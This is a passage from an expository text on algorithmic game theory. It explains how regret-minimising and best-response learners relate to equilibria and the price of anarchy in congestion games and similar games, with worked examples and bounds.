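Suppose that every player continuously adjusts its probabilities in the direction that lowers its own expected cost fastest. Then $V$ falls at a rate of at least the players' total saving from switching to $s^*$. By the dual inequality, that saving is at least $(C(x) - B)/z$, where $C(x)$ is the expected social cost. So the players get closer to $s^*$ whenever the expected social cost is above $B$.

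This cannot go on forever, because $V$ is never negative and with $k$ players it starts at $k$ or less. Over a period of length $T$, the average social cost is therefore at most

$$B + \frac{zk}{T}.$$

In affine congestion games, the pair $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$ gives $z = \tfrac32$, so the average cost is at most $\tfrac52 C(s^*) + \tfrac{3k}{2T}$. This bound holds even if the players never settle on an equilibrium.

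Ahunbay calls $V$ a generalised Lyapunov function. An ordinary Lyapunov function decreases along a system's path, which helps prove that the system settles down. If $\lambda = \mu = \tfrac12$, then $B$ is the optimal cost, and $V$ falls whenever the social cost is above the optimum. If $B$ is larger, $V$ may rise while the cost is below $B$, so the argument bounds the average cost but doesn't show that the players ever reach $s^*$.

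## What do the bounds say about players who learn?

Players who adjust their choices from round to round may never settle on an equilibrium, but a smoothness bound still limits their average cost. The bound requires only that each player has low regret, meaning that over time the player does not do much worse than it would have done with the best fixed strategy.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose the players repeat a game for $T$ rounds and produce the outcomes $s^1, \dots, s^T$. Player $i$'s average external regret is

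$$R_i = \max_{s'_i}\ \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(C_i(s^t) - C_i(s'_i, s^t_{-i})\big).$$

This is how much the player would have saved per round by playing the best fixed strategy throughout, if the others had acted as they did. For average swap regret, the comparison is with the best rule $\delta_i$ that replaces each strategy with another:

$$\max_{\delta_i}\ \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(C_i(s^t) - C_i(\delta_i(s^t_i), s^t_{-i})\big).$$

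A rule can replace every strategy with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

External regret and swap regret can differ a lot. Suppose each player in the two-link game can add a pointless private detour that costs 0.4. The players always take the detour and swap links every round, so they never collide. Each has a cost of 1.4 per round. A player who had stayed on one link without the detour would have met the other player in half of the rounds, at an average cost of 1.5, so external regret is $-0.1$. But keeping each round's link and skipping the detour would have saved 0.4 every round, so swap regret is 0.4.

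### From regret to equilibrium

The record of play is the distribution $\sigma_T$ that gives each outcome a probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which it occurred. A player's average cost over the $T$ rounds is its expected cost under $\sigma_T$. External regret therefore measures how far $\sigma_T$ is from satisfying the inequalities for a coarse correlated equilibrium, and swap regret does the same for a correlated equilibrium. If every player's external regret vanishes as $T$ grows, $\sigma_T$ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If every player's swap regret vanishes, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In either case, $\sigma_T$ may keep moving near the set without converging to a single distribution.

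In 1997, Foster and Vohra found the first learning procedure that leads to correlated equilibria. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a simpler one called regret matching. Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that the record approaches the correlated equilibria if and only if all swap regrets vanish. In regret matching, a player who last used strategy $j$ works out, for each alternative $k$, how much it would have saved on average by playing $k$ every time it played $j$. It then switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to that saving, and otherwise stays with $j$.

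Suppose a driver in the crossing game went in four of the last ten rounds and crashed in two of them. Going cost the driver 12 in total, and stopping in those four rounds would have cost 4, so stopping would have saved an average of 0.8 per round over the ten rounds. With a scaling constant of 20, a driver who went in the last round now switches to Stop with probability 0.8/20 = 0.04. To calculate this, the driver needs to know its own costs and what the other driver did, but not the other driver's costs.

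Regret matching works if all players use it. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a variant that removes a player's regret whatever the others do. There, the player draws its strategy from a stationary distribution of the switching probabilities, a device also used to prove that correlated equilibria exist.

### The repeated-play theorem

Roughgarden proves a version of the extension theorem for sequences of outcomes. Let $s^*$ be an optimum of a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game, and let $r_i^t = C_i(s^t) - C_i(s^*_i, s^t_{-i})$ be what player $i$ would have saved in round $t$ by playing $s^*_i$. Then

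$$\begin{aligned}
C(s^t) &= \sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s^t_{-i}) + \sum_i r_i^t && \text{(definition of } r_i^t)\\
&\le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s^t) + \sum_i r_i^t && \text{(smoothness)}.
\end{aligned}$$

We solve for $C(s^t)$ and average over the rounds. The average of $r_i^t$ is at most $R_i$, because $s^*_i$ is one of the fixed strategies that external regret takes into account. Hence

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i.$$

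For affine congestion games, the pair $(\tfrac53,\tfrac13)$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s^t) \le \tfrac52\,C(s^*) + \tfrac32\sum_i R_i.$$

The proof does not mention how the players choose. They can use different algorithms, or have low regret by luck.

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) proved the first bounds of this type in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*. They defined the price of total anarchy as the worst ratio of average cost to optimal cost when every player's external regret vanishes, and showed that it is 5/2 for affine congestion games. It also matched the ordinary price of anarchy in most of the other games they studied. The main exception was the game with many links where the cost is the load on the fullest link. Correlation can raise that cost, as in the example with 91 links.

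Some of their guarantees hold even if other players behave arbitrarily. In a valid utility game with nondecreasing welfare, if $k$ players have no regret and any number of others behave arbitrarily, average welfare is still at least half of what the $k$ players could achieve on their own. Blum and colleagues also consider a game in which $k$ souvenir sellers choose places in a city each day and $n$ tourists buy from the first seller they meet. A seller with no regret sells to at least $n/(2k-2)$ tourists a day on average, slightly more than half of an equal share, wherever the others set up. In some games, however, there is no limit to how badly off a few arbitrary players can make the regret-minimising players.

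### How fast does regret fall?

If a player's costs lie in a range of width $h$ and it has $m$ strategies, a well-tuned version of the weighted majority algorithm keeps its expected average external regret below

$$h\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}.$$

The algorithm gives each strategy a weight, lowers the weights of strategies that would have been costly, and chooses a strategy with probability proportional to its weight.

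In the three-player game that attains the ratio 5/2, each player has two strategies and costs lie between 1 and 3, so the regret term in the bound is at most about $5.3/\sqrt T$. After 312 rounds, this term is below 0.3, which is a tenth of the optimal cost. Reducing it to a hundredth of the optimal cost takes about 31,000 rounds, because the term only halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

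The number of strategies has little effect on the rate. With $2^{50}$ routes instead of two, the bound on regret is only about seven times as large. Keeping a weight for each route would be impractical, but Blum and colleagues point to a method by Kalai and Vempala that only needs to find the best route for given travel times, which a shortest-path algorithm does quickly. The textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* explains that drivers who observe only the travel time on their own route can also keep external regret small.

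Average swap regret can also fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, but the classical algorithms need a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of strategies. Piliouras and colleagues review the recent improvements. In 2024, Dagan and others and, separately, Peng and Rubinstein removed this polynomial dependence, but their methods can take a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ to reach an average swap regret of $\varepsilon$. They therefore suit players who have very many strategies and don't need high accuracy. Average swap regret falls faster when all the players use the same suitable algorithm, because each player's opponents then change their behaviour gradually. Anagnostides, Farina, Kroer and others showed in 2022 that total swap regret can then grow only like $\log T$, so the average falls roughly like $1/T$.

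For the 5/2 bound none of this is necessary, since external regret is enough.

### Averages and single rounds

The theorem limits the average cost, but individual rounds can cost much more. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing forever repeat an eleven-round cycle in which car 1 goes alone five times, car 2 goes alone five times, and both go once and crash. Each outcome occurs as often as in the crash-prone correlated equilibrium, so neither driver has any swap regret after each full cycle. Their total cost averages 2 per round but reaches 12 in every crash. Blum and colleagues give similar cycles to show that learners without regret need not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

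Players can also learn by best-response play, in which one player at a time switches to its best strategy against the others' current choices. The repeated-play theorem has no general counterpart for best-response play. Roughgarden cites a result by Mirrokni and Vetta that in some valid utility games with $k$ players, best-response play reaches only outcomes with $1/k$ of the maximum welfare, even though every coarse correlated equilibrium has at least half.

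A game with ten firms shows how this can happen. Each firm has a home market worth 1 that no other firm can enter. It can instead enter a shared market worth 1.1, where one firm takes everything. To choose the winner, each firm present names a number from 0 to 9. They add up the numbers and divide by the number of firms present, and the remainder determines the winner's place on a list of those firms. Whatever numbers the others name, a firm can always name one that makes it the winner.

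A firm that best-responds will therefore leave home and take the shared market, and the next firm to move will take it from that firm. Once every firm has had a turn, all ten are in the shared market and none ever leaves. Welfare stays at 1.1, whereas nine firms at home and one in the shared market would produce 10.1. Firms without regret would each earn at least 1 on average, because they could have earned that by staying at home, so welfare would average at least 10.

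In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) study sets of outcomes that best-response play can enter but not leave, such as the outcomes with all ten firms in the shared market. They propose the average welfare in the worst such set as a separate measure of inefficiency.

Congestion games are safer because each improving move lowers the potential $\Phi$. Roughgarden proves a guarantee for the case where the player with the most to gain always moves next. Call a round bad if the players' total saving from switching alone to $s^*$ is at least $\varepsilon(1-\mu)C(s)$. In every other round, the smoothness inequality gives

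$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{(1-\mu)(1-\varepsilon)}\,C(s^*).$$

In a bad round, one of the $k$ players can save at least $1/k$ of that total. Since $\Phi(s) \le C(s)$, that player's move lowers the potential by at least a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\mu)/k$. The potential cannot fall below its minimum, so the number of bad rounds is limited. With ten players, affine costs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fraction is $1/150$. If the potential starts at 20 times its minimum, there are at most $150 \ln 20 \approx 449$ bad rounds. In every other round, the cost is at most 2.78 times the optimum.

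A similar result holds with high probability if the next player to move is chosen at random. With no restriction on who moves, players can take exponentially many moves to reach a reasonable cost, even with affine costs.

### Do learners reach the worst equilibria?

Piliouras and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds describe outcomes that learning players would rarely reach. Part of their argument is about the pure equilibria that make the 5/2 bound tight.

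In the three-player game, suppose the other two players use their short strategies with probabilities $p$ and $q$. A short calculation shows that a player's expected cost is then lower on its short strategy than on its long one by exactly

$$p + q.$$

The bad equilibrium, in which everyone plays long, exists only because each player is then exactly indifferent between the long and short strategies. If there is any chance that either of the other two will play short, short is strictly better. The potential is also at its maximum at this equilibrium, so players whose moves lower the potential move away from it.

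We can follow this movement with the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of weighted majority. It raises the probability of a strategy at a rate proportional to that probability and to how far the strategy's cost is below the player's average. If all three players use the short strategy with the same probability $p$, the dynamic is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p).$$

From any positive starting value, $p$ rises to 1 and the players reach the optimum. They leave the bad equilibrium slowly, though. Reaching $p = \tfrac12$ takes ten times as long from $p = 0.01$ as from $p = 0.1$. Piliouras and colleagues prove a similar instability for the four-player network with three towns, where the bad equilibrium attracts players from a few directions and repels them in others.

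Their second criticism is that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They prove that this can happen in linear congestion games and valid utility games, and that some algorithms without external regret play dominated strategies in every round. For example, the players with the pointless detours could each follow a script that alternates between the links, always with a detour, and switch to weighted majority if the other player stopped cooperating.

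But such algorithms have to be designed for the purpose. Players who use weighted majority abandon the detour, because in every round the weight of "link A with detour" falls relative to that of "link A". Vanishing swap regret also rules out the detour. The total cost in the example is 2.8, or 1.4 times the optimum, so the bound of 5/2 holds even for players who take the detour.

Play can be unpredictable even when swap regret vanishes. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six players and two strategies each in which the replicator dynamic is chaotic, although average swap regret falls like $1/T$. With only two strategies per player, bounding external regret also bounds swap regret. The chaos arises only if the players start in matching pairs, which has probability zero when starting points are random. In simulations, small departures from this symmetry led the players into different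 cycles depending on the exact disturbance. These results are consistent with the repeated-play theorem, which does not cover the order of the outcomes.

When players react too strongly to cost differences, the bound can fail. Suppose a continuum of drivers chooses each day between two roads that cost $x$ when a share $x$ of the traffic uses them. If one road cost $d$ more than the other, the drivers multiply their odds of choosing it the next day by $e^{-8d}$. From almost any starting point, the traffic ends up swinging between the roads, with about 98 per cent on one road one day and on the other the next. The average cost is about 0.96, compared with 0.5 for an even split. This ratio of 1.92 exceeds the bound of 4/3 for affine costs. With costs of $x^p$, the ratio approaches $2^p$ as the reactions become stronger.

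The bound does not apply here because the drivers have large regret. A driver who stayed on one road would have an average cost of 0.5. If the drivers reacted less strongly over time, their regret would vanish. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) show that regret-minimising traffic approaches an approximate equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues object that this can require unrealistic caution. To guarantee low regret relative to the equilibrium cost, drivers must scale their reactions to the highest delay that could occur. With $m$ roads and costs of degree $p$, the time needed to reach low regret can grow like $m^{2p}$. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem to short periods. Anyone with data on actual play can check whether the objection holds by computing the players' regret.

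### How bad can a stable equilibrium be?

An upper bound is wrong only if some play that meets its conditions exceeds it, and none of these examples does. A planner may still want to know whether 5/2 is much too pessimistic for equilibria that players would stay in.

One way to find out is to measure how firmly the players prefer their equilibrium strategies. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, use the stability margin

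$$S = \frac{\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - C(s)}{C(s)},$$

which is the total extra cost to the players if each switched alone to its strategy in the optimum, as a share of the equilibrium cost. If $S = 0$, every player is indifferent. In a smooth game without tolls, the definition gives $(1+S)\,C(s) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s)$, and so

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu+S}.$$

For affine costs this is $5/(2+3S)$. The repeated-play theorem gives the same formula if we treat the margin as negative regret. If players do better than they would have done by playing $s^*_i$, their average cost is below the 5/2 bound.

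Changing the costs in the three-player game shows that the formula is exact for affine costs with $S$ between 0 and 1. If we raise the costs of the resources $u$ relative to those of the resources $v$, each player strictly prefers a long strategy as long as the others play long strategies too.

| Cost of each $u$ | Cost of each $v$ | Ratio to optimum | Margin $S$ | Learners reach the bad equilibrium if $p$ starts below |
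|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 2.5 | 0 | never |
| $3x$ | $2x$ | 2.2 | 1/11 | 0.10 |
| $2x$ | $x$ | 2 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| $3x$ | $x$ | 1.75 | 2/7 | 0.25 |

In the last column, all three players start with the same positive probability $p$ of playing short and follow the replicator dynamic. In the third row, for example, each player's cost is 6 in the bad equilibrium, 7 if that player switches alone and 3 in the optimum. Learners who start mostly on the long strategies stay there, at twice the optimal cost.

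Hill and colleagues prove that in any congestion game that attains the worst ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium strategy and its strategy in the optimum. This also holds with tolls that depend only on the road's own cost function. They use a linear programme to compute bounds for given margins, and these bounds improve on the simple formula for some cubic costs. In their computations, the bound falls as the margin grows, both without tolls and with the three kinds of toll they tested.

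They conclude that worst-case equilibria are likely to be rare. That is reasonable for equilibria that attain the worst ratio exactly, but the table shows that slightly better ones can be stable. As the costs of $u$ and $v$ approach equality, the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 5/2 while the players still strictly prefer their equilibrium strategies. So for affine games, knowing that an equilibrium is strict does not improve the 5/2 bound. However, the starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium become rarer as the ratio rises, which supports the claim that typical learners do better.

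Another way to exclude fragile equilibria is to require that an equilibrium survive small mistakes. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, the strategies are the limit of what players would do if everyone chose every strategy with a small probability. The bad equilibrium in the original three-player game fails this test, because any mistake by the others makes the short strategy better. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, across games with polynomial costs of degree $d$, the worst ratio for perfect equilibria still grows at least as fast as $d^{\,cd}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In individual games, though, perfect equilibria can be arbitrarily more efficient than those that learning usually reaches.

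### When efficiency makes equilibria easy to reach

If a smoothness argument proves that every equilibrium is fully efficient, some simple learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* proves this for games with payoffs, and the same reasoning applies to games with costs.

If $\lambda/(1-\mu) = 1$, then by the repeated-play theorem the average cost exceeds the optimum by at most $\frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i$. The average cost cannot be below the optimum, so the sum of the players' regrets cannot be negative.

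In ordinary gradient descent, a player shifts its probabilities in the direction that would have lowered its cost in the last round. In optimistic gradient descent, the player also assumes that the next round will resemble the last one. When all players use the optimistic version with small enough steps, their total regret over $T$ rounds is at most a constant minus a multiple of the sum of the squared changes in their strategies. Since total regret cannot be negative, that sum must stay bounded. The changes in strategy therefore have to slow down eventually, and a player whose strategy hardly changes has almost nothing to gain by deviating.

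Two-player games whose payoffs always have the same sum meet the condition, by the minimax theorem. Ordinary gradient descent can still fail in such games. Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to make $xy$ small while the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$. With steps of size 0.1, ordinary gradient descent increases the distance from the equilibrium by about half a per cent every round, so the players spiral outwards. Optimistic gradient descent reduces the distance by about half a per cent every round.

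The result also covers games in which the smoothness bound approaches full efficiency as the number of players grows, as it does in some large markets. The learners then reach an outcome in which all but a vanishing share of players are close to their best response, though the rest may still have much to gain by deviating. This holds however slowly the bound approaches full efficiency in some classes, such as games where each player interacts with a limited number of neighbours, but other classes require it to do so fast enough.

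Without a smoothness proof, equilibria can be efficient but still hard to find. If the payoffs of three or more players always have the same sum, every outcome has the same welfare, so every equilibrium is efficient, but finding a Nash equilibrium can be as hard as in general games.
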